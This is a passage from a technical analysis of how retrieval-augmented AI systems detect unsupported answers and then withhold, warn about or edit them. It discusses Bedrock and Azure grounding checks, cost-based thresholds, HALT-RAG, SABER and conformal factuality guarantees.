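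A system has to withhold an answer before the user reads it, but many chat assistants stream their answers, displaying text as the model generates it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to run a guardrail on streamed text. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock checks each portion of text before sending it, which causes a delay. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each portion immediately and checks it in the background. If it finds a problem, it blocks only the text that follows, so the user may already have read the error.

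Synchronous mode avoids showing unchecked text, but a fragment of an answer can be hard to judge. For Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks. The first 50 characters of the bank's wrong answer are "The transaction charges associated with the credit", which contain no claim to check. The false figure comes in the next portion. A longer interval would give the detector more text to judge at once, but the user would wait longer for each portion.

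Relevance is harder to check during streaming. Bedrock scores each portion of an answer and treats the whole answer as relevant if any portion is, so it can't classify an answer as irrelevant until the last portion has arrived. AWS acknowledges that users may receive an irrelevant answer in full before Bedrock marks it.

The safest way to withhold is to let the generator finish, check the complete answer, and only then display anything. If the generator takes eight seconds to write an answer, the user would wait eight seconds plus the time for the check, instead of starting to read after perhaps one second. Every user would face this delay, including the great majority whose answers pass.

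An application could instead stream the answer and delete it if the check fails. But a customer who has read the 23.99% figure may remember it, so deletion works more like an emphatic warning than like withholding. An ordinary warning is easier to combine with streaming because it can appear when the score is ready, though that may be too late for someone who stopped reading after the first sentence.

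### What "over 75%" leaves out

AWS's launch post for the check, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), advertised that Guardrails "filters over 75% hallucinated responses" in RAG and summarization. AWS repeated the figure in *Build responsible AI applications with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). This is a recall figure, which is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a system that blocked three-quarters of all answers at random would also filter about 75% of the hallucinations. The launch post gives no false-alarm rate.

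The table shows what 75% recall could mean for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsupported. The false-alarm rates are made up.

| False-alarm rate | Unsupported answers blocked | Supported answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 75 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 74% |
| 10% | 75 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 45% |
| 40% | 75 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 17% |

All three rows are consistent with the advertisement, but few operators would accept the last one. The launch post also omits the threshold that produced the 75% figure.

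In April 2026, AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, gave no accuracy figure for the grounding check. It advertised "up to 99% accuracy" for a different feature, Automated Reasoning checks, which use formal logic to compare an answer with a policy that Bedrock derives from a document such as a staff manual. A customer could easily mistake this figure for the accuracy of the grounding check.

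A less favorable result comes from a competitor, Blue Guardrails. Its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* covers seven detectors, including the company's own, on 483 answers to questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centers. Bedrock classified 62.3% of the answers correctly, the highest figure among the six detectors other than the company's own. About 45% of the answers should have been flagged, so a detector that flagged none would have been right about 55% of the time, only about seven points below Bedrock.

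Blue Guardrails created the benchmark and reports 94.4% accuracy for its own product, so it had an incentive to choose a test on which its rivals would do badly. It chose Bedrock's threshold using the same answers on which it then measured accuracy, which usually makes a detector look better than it is. But it chose the threshold that gave the highest F1, and a different threshold might have given higher accuracy. The result is weak evidence about Bedrock in general, but it still gives an operator with long medical documents a good reason to measure the check's errors before letting it block answers.

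### When withholding costs less than showing

AWS advises customers to set a high threshold where they can tolerate little inaccuracy, such as in a customer-facing financial application, but warns that a higher threshold blocks more answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as the simple formula below shows. The formula and its figures are illustrations and do not come from Amazon.

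Let p be the chance that an answer is unsupported, L the cost of showing an unsupported answer, and W the cost of withholding a supported one. Assume for now that showing a supported answer and withholding an unsupported one cost nothing. The expected costs are then

show: p × L

withhold: (1 − p) × W.

Withholding is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to

p > W / (W + L).

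If showing an unsupported answer does 10 units of harm and withholding a supported one does 2, the operator should withhold the answer when p, the probability that it is unsupported, is above 2/12, or about 0.17. Multiplying both harms by the same number doesn't change this threshold, so the operator only has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other.

A calibrated support score equals 1 − p, so the threshold on the score is L / (W + L). The same formula gives the values of W and L that would justify a particular threshold.

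| Threshold on a calibrated support score | Cost of showing an unsupported answer, relative to withholding a supported one |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | The same |
| 0.70 | 2.3 times |
| 0.85 | 5.7 times |
| 0.99 | 99 times |

A threshold of 0.5 thus treats showing a wrong answer and withholding a correct one as equally bad. That seems unsuitable for a tool that answers questions about drug doses, and it may also be unsuitable for one that answers questions about opening hours. If showing a wrong closing time matters less than withholding a correct one, the threshold should be below 0.5. Bedrock lets operators create several guardrails, so a company could use a different threshold for each application.

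These conversions do not apply directly to Bedrock. AWS calls its scores "confidence scores" but does not describe them as calibrated, so the operator has to use labeled answers to estimate what share of answers with a given score are unsupported.

The quantum computing example shows what is wrong with the assumption that withholding an unsupported answer costs nothing. Some unsupported answers are true, and the user would have been glad to have them. Let t be the share of unsupported answers that are true, and suppose that withholding one of these costs W, just like withholding a supported answer, while showing it does no harm. If L is now the cost of showing a false one, withholding is cheaper when

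p × (1 − t) > W / (W + L).

If half the unsupported answers are true, the operator in the example should withhold only when p is above 0.33, twice the earlier value. An operator whose users must be able to trace each statement to a document would set t to zero.

### Adding a warning as a third choice

A warning keeps the answer available, but it has costs of its own. Let w be the cost of warning about a supported answer, for instance the time a user spends checking something that was right. In the formulas that follow, r is the share of the harm from an unsupported answer that remains after a warning, not the detector's recall. If a warning had no effect, r would be 1, and if it prevented all the harm, r would be 0. The expected cost is

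warn: p × r × L + (1 − p) × w.

Comparing this with the other two costs gives the range in which warning is best. A warning is cheaper than simply showing the answer when

p > w / (w + (1 − r) × L),

and withholding is cheaper than warning when

p > (W − w) / (W − w + r × L).

L is still 10 and W is still 2, and a needless warning causes a loss of 0.2. If 70% of the harm remains after a warning, the first limit is 0.2 / 3.2, or about 0.06, and the second is 1.8 / 8.8, or about 0.20. The operator minimizes expected loss by showing the answer when p is below 0.06, warning when it is between 0.06 and 0.20, and withholding the answer when it is above 0.20. The table gives the expected losses at four values of p for this warning and for a much less effective one.

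| Chance that the answer is unsupported | Show | Warn, r = 0.7 | Warn, r = 0.95 | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 0.18 | 1.80 | 1.42 | 1.87 | 1.64 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.99 | 1.40 |

With r at 0.95, warning is never the cheapest action. It would not become cheaper than showing the answer until p reached 0.29, but withholding is already the better choice from 0.17. For warning to be best at any value of p, the first limit has to be lower than the second, which happens only when

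r < 1 − w / W.

A warning is worth considering only if the share of harm it prevents is greater than the ratio of the cost of a needless warning to the cost of a needless refusal. With these costs, r has to be below 0.9. The condition doesn't include L, so an operator can check it without estimating how much harm an unsupported answer does.

An operator using calibrated support scores would need two thresholds here, to withhold answers that score below 0.80 and show a warning with those that score between 0.80 and 0.94. Bedrock's BLOCK action provides only one threshold for grounding. But an application could read the grounding score from Bedrock's output, as Caylent's code does, and apply both thresholds itself.

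The rule also works for a detector that returns only a verdict, if p for flagged answers is set to the detector's precision. When 35% of answers are unsupported, the earlier detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a precision of 81%, so the operator should withhold the answers it flags. About 11% of the answers it passes are also unsupported, which is enough to justify a warning on those too. When only 3% of answers are unsupported, precision falls to about 20%, and warning is slightly better than withholding for flagged answers.

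At that low base rate, the delay needed for withholding could outweigh its benefit. In 1,000 answers, the detector flags 24 unsupported ones and 97 supported ones. Withholding them all prevents 240 units of harm and causes 194, for a net gain of 46. Warning prevents only 72 units but causes about 19, for a net gain of about 53. If making users wait for the complete answer causes just 0.05 units of harm per answer, the delay adds 50 units, which makes withholding worse than having no detector. Warnings can avoid this delay because the notice can follow the streamed text.

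All of this depends heavily on r, which is the hardest of these quantities to guess. It may not be constant, since frequent false alarms could raise it. A more forceful warning might lower r but raise w, because more people would abandon sound answers. A warning so alarming that everyone ignored the answer would have the same effect as withholding it. Measuring r requires experiments that record what people do when they receive right and wrong answers, with and without warnings, because tests of a detector cannot measure it.

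## HALT-RAG and SABER: choosing a threshold from labelled answers

The cost rule gives a threshold only for calibrated scores, and most operators can't assume that theirs are calibrated. They can instead label a sample of answers by hand and count the right and wrong decisions each possible threshold would have produced. The HALT-RAG detector picks its threshold from such counts by a fixed rule. Published results for SABER, a question-answering system that can reply "I don't know", cover 19 thresholds and show how many correct answers users lose as the threshold rises.

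### HALT-RAG's rule: the highest F1 above a precision floor

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) builds its detector mostly from existing parts. The detector cuts the source and the answer into windows of 320 tokens, and two ready-made entailment models score pairs of source and answer windows. It takes the highest and average scores and adds simple text features, including the lengths of the source and answer and the number of words they share. A small classifier, trained on labelled answers, learns how much weight to give each feature.

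To calibrate the output, Goswami and Kurra divided the labelled answers into five parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other four. They then fitted a curve that converts these scores into the observed share of unsupported answers. After this step, the scores differed from the observed share by about 0.01 on average. They seem to have reported results on the same answers they used to fit the curve and choose the thresholds, which probably makes the results look slightly too good.

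Based on the paper's rule and results, HALT-RAG's score appears to be the probability that an answer is unsupported, so HALT-RAG flags answers that score above the threshold. The table subtracts each threshold from 1 to convert it to a support score. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall because half of the test answers are unsupported.

| Task | HALT-RAG's threshold | As a support score | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
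|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 0.377 | 0.623 | 71.2% | 85.1% | 34% | 0.776 |
| Question answering | 0.395 | 0.605 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 2% | 0.979 |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 0.579 | 70.6% | 77.6% | 32% | 0.739 |

For each task, Goswami and Kurra discarded every threshold with a precision below 0.70 and chose the one with the highest F1 from the rest. This minimum rules out thresholds that reach a high F1 by flagging nearly everything, as GPT-4-turbo did on RAGTruth's business descriptions. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) found another case in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, where they tested several small detectors on summaries. The detector with the highest F1, 0.658, flagged 99% of the unsupported summaries with a precision of 0.49.

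All three of HALT-RAG's thresholds are below 0.5, which is what maximizing F1 usually produces. F1 can be written as

2 × unsupported answers flagged / (all answers flagged + all unsupported answers).

Flagging one more answer, with probability p of being unsupported, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is greater than half the current F1. With calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half the F1 it achieves, which is about 0.39 for the summaries. For dialogue it would be about 0.37, so the precision floor probably raised the threshold to 0.421.

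An operator who adopts this rule also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.377 is right if showing an unsupported summary is about 1.7 times as bad as withholding a supported one. The precision floor is also less protective than it looks, because precision falls when fewer summaries are unsupported. If only 10% were unsupported, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 22%.

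### HaluEval's unsupported answers were written to order

The F1 of 0.979 on question answering is far higher than any detector has achieved on naturally occurring errors, mostly because the test data come from HaluEval.

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) built its question-answering set from 10,000 questions in an existing dataset, HotpotQA, with their passages and correct answers. ChatGPT was told to write two plausible wrong answers to each question, for instance by contradicting the passage or misreading the question, and then pick the more convincing one. In the example in the prompt, the passage says that drivers reach a Kentucky byway from U.S. Highway 60, and the wrong answer is U.S. Highway 70.

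The correct and wrong answers thus have different origins, and they differ in ways unrelated to the passages. Friel and Sanyal (2023) found in *ChainPoll* that the wrong answers averaged 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers were under 25 characters, but only 5% of the wrong ones were. A rule that ignored the passages and flagged every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have a recall of about 95%, a false-alarm rate of about 10% and an F1 of about 0.93.

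HALT-RAG's features include answer length. Goswami and Kurra attribute the high F1 on question answering to the questions being short and self-contained, but length seems the likelier explanation. They don't report a test on question answering without the length features. Length is a much weaker clue in RAGTruth, although *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that naturally occurring wrong answers also tend to be longer.

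Another oddity of HaluEval is that its unsupported answers share more words with the passages than its correct ones do. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore counted overlap as a sign of error, and overlap alone had an AUROC of 0.817 on question answering. In a live system, that rule could flag answers for quoting the passage faithfully. An entailment model that they had not trained on HaluEval had an F1 of only 0.725 on the same task. Much of HALT-RAG's lead over that model probably comes from learning HaluEval's quirks.

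Naturally occurring errors provide fewer such shortcuts. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* plots answers by how an entailment model represents them. Unsupported answers are separate from supported ones in HaluEval, but the two are mixed together in RAGTruth, where the errors occur naturally.

Deliberately created errors can still be useful for training. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on errors planted in scientific peer reviews caught all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, which implies roughly 250 false alarms, so only about one flag in 14 was right. An operator would have needed to choose a new threshold on real reviews before using the detector's flags to withhold text.

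### Declining to judge an answer is different from withholding it

HALT-RAG can also give no verdict when its score is close to the threshold. Goswami and Kurra tested this by leaving out the roughly 10% of answers with scores closest to the threshold. For summaries, precision rose from 71.2% to 79.8%. The published F1 implies that recall fell from 85% to about 77%, so part of the gain in precision came from flagging fewer summaries.

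Goswami and Kurra report a "coverage" of 89.4% for this setting, meaning the share of summaries that received a verdict. It does not measure how many summaries users receive. Of 1,000 summaries, 106 would have no verdict. Showing them all would expose users to every unsupported summary in that group, while withholding them all would deprive users of the supported ones. An operator with staff to spare could send the 106 to a person, which is probably the best use of a detector that does not always give a verdict.

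### SABER: what each threshold costs in correct answers

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for questions on which a model's memory and the retrieved passage may disagree. The model writes one candidate answer from memory and another from the passage, with three samples of reasoning for each. Two small classifiers use the model's hidden states to estimate the probability that each candidate is correct. SABER returns the candidate with the higher probability, or replies "I don't know" if both probabilities are below the threshold. SABER decides after the model has written the candidates but before the user sees one, so withholding saves no computation.

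The error rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered. Zhu and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer and did not check whether the passage supported it. An answer copied from a misleading passage therefore counts as wrong, though the detectors described so far should give it a high support score. The results are still useful because they show how errors trade off against coverage, which is much the same problem whether a score measures correctness or support.

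A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered questions against coverage, with one point per threshold. A lower curve is better because it means fewer errors for the same number of answers. The table below gives five points on the curve for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The last two columns convert the percentages into counts per 100 questions asked.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answered questions | Wrong answers shown | Correct answers shown |
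|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 22.8 | 61.2 |
| 0.30 | 74.3% | 21.0% | 15.6 | 58.7 |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 54.5 |
| 0.70 | 57.0% | 12.7% | 7.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.95 | 41.2% | 7.8% | 3.2 | 38.0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 removes about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions but also removes 2 to 3 correct ones. Raising it further to 0.50 removes another 5 wrong answers and 4 correct ones. Going from 0.70 to 0.95 is a much worse trade-off because it removes 4 wrong answers but 12 correct ones. The error rate falls at every step, so an operator who watched only that rate would keep raising the threshold long after it stopped being worthwhile.

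With these counts, the operator can apply the cost rule without calibrated scores. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a lost correct one, raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as it removes at least one wrong answer for every two correct ones lost. In the full set of 19 thresholds, this holds up to about 0.80.

The error rates are not typical of RAG systems. Zhu and colleagues used datasets built around conflicts between the model's memory and the retrieved passage, and many of the passages had been altered to mislead. They also trained the classifiers on about 55,000 labelled questions from the same datasets, far more than most operators will have.

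### Withholding at random, and comparison at equal coverage

Some studies calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, including those the system declined to answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that withholding answers at random lowers this rate "without improving a single decision". Each wrong answer withheld reduces the number of wrong answers but not the number of questions.

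SABER removes more wrong answers than random withholding would at the same coverage. At a threshold of 0.05, it answers 84 of 100 questions. Withholding 9.7 of those at random would remove about 2.6 wrong answers and 7.1 correct ones. The hallucination rate would fall from 22.8% to 20.1%, but the error rate among answered questions would stay at 27.1%. SABER reached the same coverage by removing 7.2 wrong answers and 2.5 correct ones.

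The error rate among answered questions also has a weakness, because a system can lower it by answering only the easiest questions. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first model hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it correctly answers only about 5% of them, against 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at recognizing its own errors, since the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

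A fair comparison therefore sets both systems to the same coverage and compares their error rates. One system that Zhu and colleagues tested against SABER prompts the model to weigh the document's reliability and admit when it doesn't know. With Llama-3.1-8B, it answered 59.8% of questions, and 28.8% of its answers were wrong. SABER answers 65% of questions at its default threshold, so the fairer comparison is with a threshold of 0.60, where it answers 60.8% with an error rate of 14.3%.

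Zhang and colleagues used this method to compare two ways of withholding answers: training the generator to abstain, or leaving it unchanged and withholding its low-scoring answers afterwards. For the first, they tested TruthRL, which rewards a model for correct answers and penalizes wrong ones more than refusals. The tests covered three models and three sets of factual questions, without retrieved passages. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 26.9% with TruthRL and 31.3% when the original models' answers were withheld based on semantic entropy.

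TruthRL's advantage came almost entirely from better answers. In both methods, the original model had answered between 84% and 85% of the withheld questions wrongly. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only for accuracy and then used a probe to withhold answers, the error rate was 26.0%. Withholding answers afterwards also lets an operator change the threshold at any time. The coverage of a model trained to refuse is more or less fixed, and retraining TruthRL with different rewards for refusal changed it by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine settings. The result has not been tested in RAG.

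### Labels from the operator's own traffic

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024), written at the investment company BlackRock, sets out a procedure for regulated businesses. The operator first decides how many errors of each kind are acceptable, then collects labelled answers, picks the threshold on one part of them and checks it on the rest. The check matters because, when many thresholds are tried on a small sample, the best one does well partly by chance. Faujdar and Kadvani, for example, chose their thresholds on 1,000 answers and applied them unchanged to 2,000 others.

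The labelled answers should come from the operator's own users and documents. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, and SABER's results show why. When Zhu and colleagues left the dataset ConflictBank out of the training data, SABER's accuracy on it with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.7% to 54.3%. On most of the other datasets, accuracy fell by about three points or less. An operator can't know in advance which kind of dataset its own questions will resemble. HALT-RAG's thresholds carry a similar risk because Goswami and Kurra tested it only with clean, relevant sources, and a live search also returns irrelevant ones.

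The number of labels needed depends mainly on how rare unsupported answers are. If 10% of answers are unsupported, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 unsupported answers. A detector that flags 16 of those 20 has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. With 1,000 labelled answers, about 100 of them unsupported, the margin of error falls to about 8 percentage points either way. If only 3% of answers are unsupported, the same margin would take more than 3,000 labels. An operator can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the low-scoring answers, where most of the errors should be, and weighting the results by how common each score is in real traffic.

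Zhu and colleagues note that SABER's training labels have to be collected again for every new model, because they record which questions one particular model answered correctly. Further training of the same model can also make scores less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often made a model's own confidence a worse predictor of its errors, while a probe refitted on new labels still predicted them well.

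A detector like HALT-RAG, which reads only text, can run on a new generator's answers without retraining, and its old threshold may still be suitable. When the detectors in *HalluPeer* were tested on errors planted by a different model, their F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But planted errors may differ from those a generator makes on its own, so the operator should still label a few hundred of the new generator's answers before using the old threshold to withhold any.

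## Removing or rewriting only the unsupported claims

A threshold on the whole answer can only show or withhold all of it, so withholding the ultrasound answer also removes its good tip. With editing, the system deletes or rewrites only the claims that the detector flags and shows the rest. The detector must therefore locate the error, which a single score like HHEM's does not do. Deletion also helps only when the rest of the answer is worth keeping. If an answer consists of one wrong figure, deleting the figure is the same as withholding the answer, and only a rewrite can help.

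### Azure's groundedness detection and correction

Microsoft's cloud service Azure AI Content Safety can both detect and edit unsupported claims. A developer submits the answer, the source passages and, optionally, the question. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the service returns a true-or-false verdict, the proportion of the text that is unsupported, and the unsupported text itself.

In one example, a bank employee writes that the bank pays "10/hour", but the answer to a question about her pay is "12/hour". The service flags the answer, quotes "12/hour" and gives the unsupported proportion as 1, meaning the whole answer is unsupported. This number is easy to mistake for a support score. It measures how much of the text is unsupported, not how likely the detector is to be right, so an operator can't use it in the cost rule. A threshold on it would also pass a long answer with one dangerous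 unsupported sentence.

An optional reasoning mode explains each flag. In the bank example, the explanation is that the source mentions "10/hour" but not "12/hour". It labels the relation "neutral", although most readers would call it a contradiction. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* recommends the faster mode without explanations for live applications, and reasoning mode for development and debugging.

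The correction feature also returns revised text. In another of Microsoft's examples, the source lists the latest product as SuperWidget v2.2, but the answer has v2.1. The service flags the answer and returns "Our latest product is SuperWidget v2.2."

katelynrothney (2024), in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, explained the steps. A flagged sentence triggers a new request to a language model, which compares the sentence with the source. If the sentence has nothing to do with the source, the model may drop it. If some of its content comes from the source, the model rewrites it to match. All this happens before the user sees the original sentence, so correction causes the same delay as withholding, plus the time for the rewrite.

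Reasoning and correction both need a language model that the developer deploys separately, and both add fees and processing time. The English guide specifies two 2024 versions of GPT-4o. Microsoft's Chinese guide, *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, still specified an older GPT-4 Turbo in May 2026, so developers should check which models the service now accepts.

According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the sources can total up to 55,000 characters, about half of what Bedrock accepts, and the answer can have up to 7,500, compared with Bedrock's 5,000. The service works only in English and in certain regions.

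Microsoft announced correction in September 2024 and still labeled it a preview, the stage before general release, in May 2026. In June 2026, groundedness detection was also in preview in the guardrails of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft supported it there for models but not for agents, and the guardrails could only annotate or block an answer, so a developer who wants corrections has to call the separate service.

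Microsoft's documentation gives no figure for how often the detector or its corrections are right. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*, the company says correction can bring text closer to its sources but does not guarantee accuracy.

### Three repairs on 916 flagged answers

Microsoft's examples each contain one wrong fact in one short sentence. In August 2026, Mulakkayala and colleagues published a test of editing on longer answers. They used the 916 RAGTruth answers flagged by their detector, a version of Llama-2-13B trained for the task.

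A rule-based program split these answers into 7,926 claims. Their yes-or-no judge, the general language model Qwen-2.5-32B, then scored each claim. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5 went to one of three repairs:

- Removal deletes the claim.
- Replacement substitutes the piece of source text that shares the most words with the claim. If the substitute fails a check, the system deletes the claim.
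- Rewriting asks a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to revise the claim. If the revision fails the check, the system tries replacement, and deletes the claim if that fails too.

The check rejects new text that contains a number, date or name missing from the source, and asks Qwen-2.5-32B to verify the text again.

One answer claimed, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Removal deleted both claims. Replacement produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." The last two results are clearly better here because they drop the unsupported date and keep the fact a reader most needs.

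Despite its name, the rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 doubtful claims (54%). It revised 913 and replaced the other 459 with source text.

The table shows how much content remained and the share of answers in which each of three judge models still flagged unsupported content. The figure for text kept after replacement is calculated from separate results for answers with and without annotated errors.

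| Version | Text kept | Claims kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Removal | 64.3% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | About 75% | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges rank the repairs in the same order. Removal leaves the fewest answers with unsupported content but keeps the least text, while rewriting leaves the most such answers and keeps the most text. By the Qwen judge's count, removal lowered the share of answers with unsupported content by about 48 percentage points for both summaries and answers to questions, but by only 34 points for business descriptions, which made up 63% of the answers.

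### Who judged the repairs

Language models did all the judging. No person assessed whether the edited answers were accurate, complete or readable.

The Qwen model used as a judge also decided which claims to repair. If it wrongly classified a claim as supported, it may repeat the mistake as judge, which would make the repair look more successful than it was. This may partly explain why removal improved the rate by 39 points according to Qwen but by 26 according to Llama-3.1-70B. Llama is more independent, although it belongs to the same family as the detector that selected the answers. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, has no such connection, but it is of little use here because, before any editing, it flagged unsupported content in 97.7% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean.

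After removal, every remaining claim had passed Qwen's check, yet Qwen still flagged unsupported content in 54.4% of the answers when it checked them whole. Its standard evidently differs between single claims and whole answers. So the ranking of the three repairs is fairly credible, but none of the percentages is a good estimate of how many errors a user would see.

RAGTruth's human labels give a better idea of what removal does. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match the text of 6,921 claims to the annotators' marks. Removal would delete 1,035 of the 1,206 claims that overlapped a marked error (86%) and 1,549 of the 5,715 that did not (27%). The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers with no marked errors, and removal left them with about three-quarters of their text on average. Some of these edits, though probably not most, may have removed errors that the annotators missed.

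Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would have kept 451 more claims without marked errors and 83 more with them. This is better unless showing an unsupported claim does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as losing a sound one. The rule for setting the threshold on whole answers therefore also works for single claims, with W as the harm of losing one sound claim. W is usually smaller for a claim than for an answer, which justifies a somewhat stricter threshold.

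Editing can only repair what the detector finds. It had missed 203 unsupported answers, and these would reach users unchanged.

### Conformal factuality: choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Mulakkayala and colleagues fixed their threshold at 0.5 in advance, without knowing what error rate it would produce. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead start from an error rate and work out the threshold. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set limits on a model's errors. The procedure has five steps:

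1. Collect n answers to typical questions, split them into claims, and label each claim as supported or unsupported.
2. Score every claim with a detector.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims.
4. Sort the n cut-offs from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
5. In each new answer, delete all claims that score below this cut-off and join the others into a text.

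Suppose a labelled answer has four claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.40, and only the third is unsupported. The answer's cut-off is just above 0.62, which removes the unsupported claim but also the supported one at 0.40. An answer without unsupported claims has a cut-off of zero.

Suppose the operator has labelled 99 answers and accepts an error rate of 10%. The operator then uses the 90th smallest cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that cut-off is 0.78, the system deletes every claim scoring below 0.78 from new answers.

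A new answer also has a cut-off, but the operator doesn't know it because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. The 99 known cut-offs divide the scale into 100 intervals, including the one at each end. If the new question comes from the same mix as the others, the new cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of these intervals. Ninety of them lie below 0.78, so deleting claims that score below 0.78 has a 90% chance of removing every unsupported claim from the new answer.

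A 5% error rate would require the 95th smallest cut-off, and a 1% error rate the 99th, which is the largest. With 99 labelled answers, the method can guarantee an error rate below 1% only by deleting every claim.

The guarantee does not depend on the detector's quality and would hold even if the scores were random. But a poor detector gives some unsupported claims very high scores, which raises the cut-off and removes many supported claims.

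Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory, so they used Google to check whether claims were true, rather than checking whether retrieved passages supported them. They labelled 50 answers in each of three datasets. Their best practical scoring method sampled five extra answers to each question. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method removed roughly half the claims. For search-engine questions, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims.

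### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over questions like those in the labelled set, so the chance that a particular answer is free of unsupported claims may be higher or lower. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and the filtered answers are fully supported 96% of the time for easy questions and 66% of the time for hard ones. The average is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, but 34% of the answers to hard questions contain an unsupported claim.

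If the share of hard questions later doubles to 40%, the average falls to 84% with the same cut-off. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the guarantee with supplied reference texts. It failed when the new questions differed from the labelled ones, and when the researchers added distracting material. An operator who adds a new product line or replaces the generator therefore needs new labels.

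The cut-off also depends on which answers are labelled, and an unlucky sample sets it too low. Mohri and Hashimoto found that, with about 25 labelled answers at a time, the measured success rate varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With 99 labelled answers, the true success rate for one operator's cut-off would have a standard deviation of about 3 points around the 90% target.

An empty answer also counts as a success under the guarantee, because it has no unsupported claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on systems that search several times before answering, using two generators and three sets of questions. At a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered answers counted as fully supported, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims,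 and only 9.7% to 51.4% of the answers had any claims left.

In the combination where 9.7% of answers survived, at least 2.8% of all answers failed. An empty answer can't fail, so all the failures were among the surviving answers, and at least 29% of the answers a user would see (2.8 / 9.7) contained an unsupported claim. Without filtering, between 24% and 44% of answers did, depending on the combination. The filter reached its target mainly by deleting whole answers, and the few that survived may have been hardly more reliable than unfiltered ones.

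The small sample and weak score made this outcome more likely. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers at a time. For a 95% target, the formula gives position 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so the cut-off was the largest of the 30 values and a single bad answer could set it. Their score measures how similar a claim is to a retrieved document and how similar that document is to the question. "The rate is 5%" is very similar to a document that gives the rate as 4.5%, so a false claim can score almost as high as a true one.

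A better detector should preserve more of each answer. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as prompted language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation. They also found that strict targets produced many empty answers, and they recommend reporting how many answers remain and whether those still contain enough to answer the question. Rehman and Yeh's labels came from the same model that wrote the answers, so the 95% figure is also only as reliable as that model's judgment of its own claims.

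### How an edit can make an answer worse

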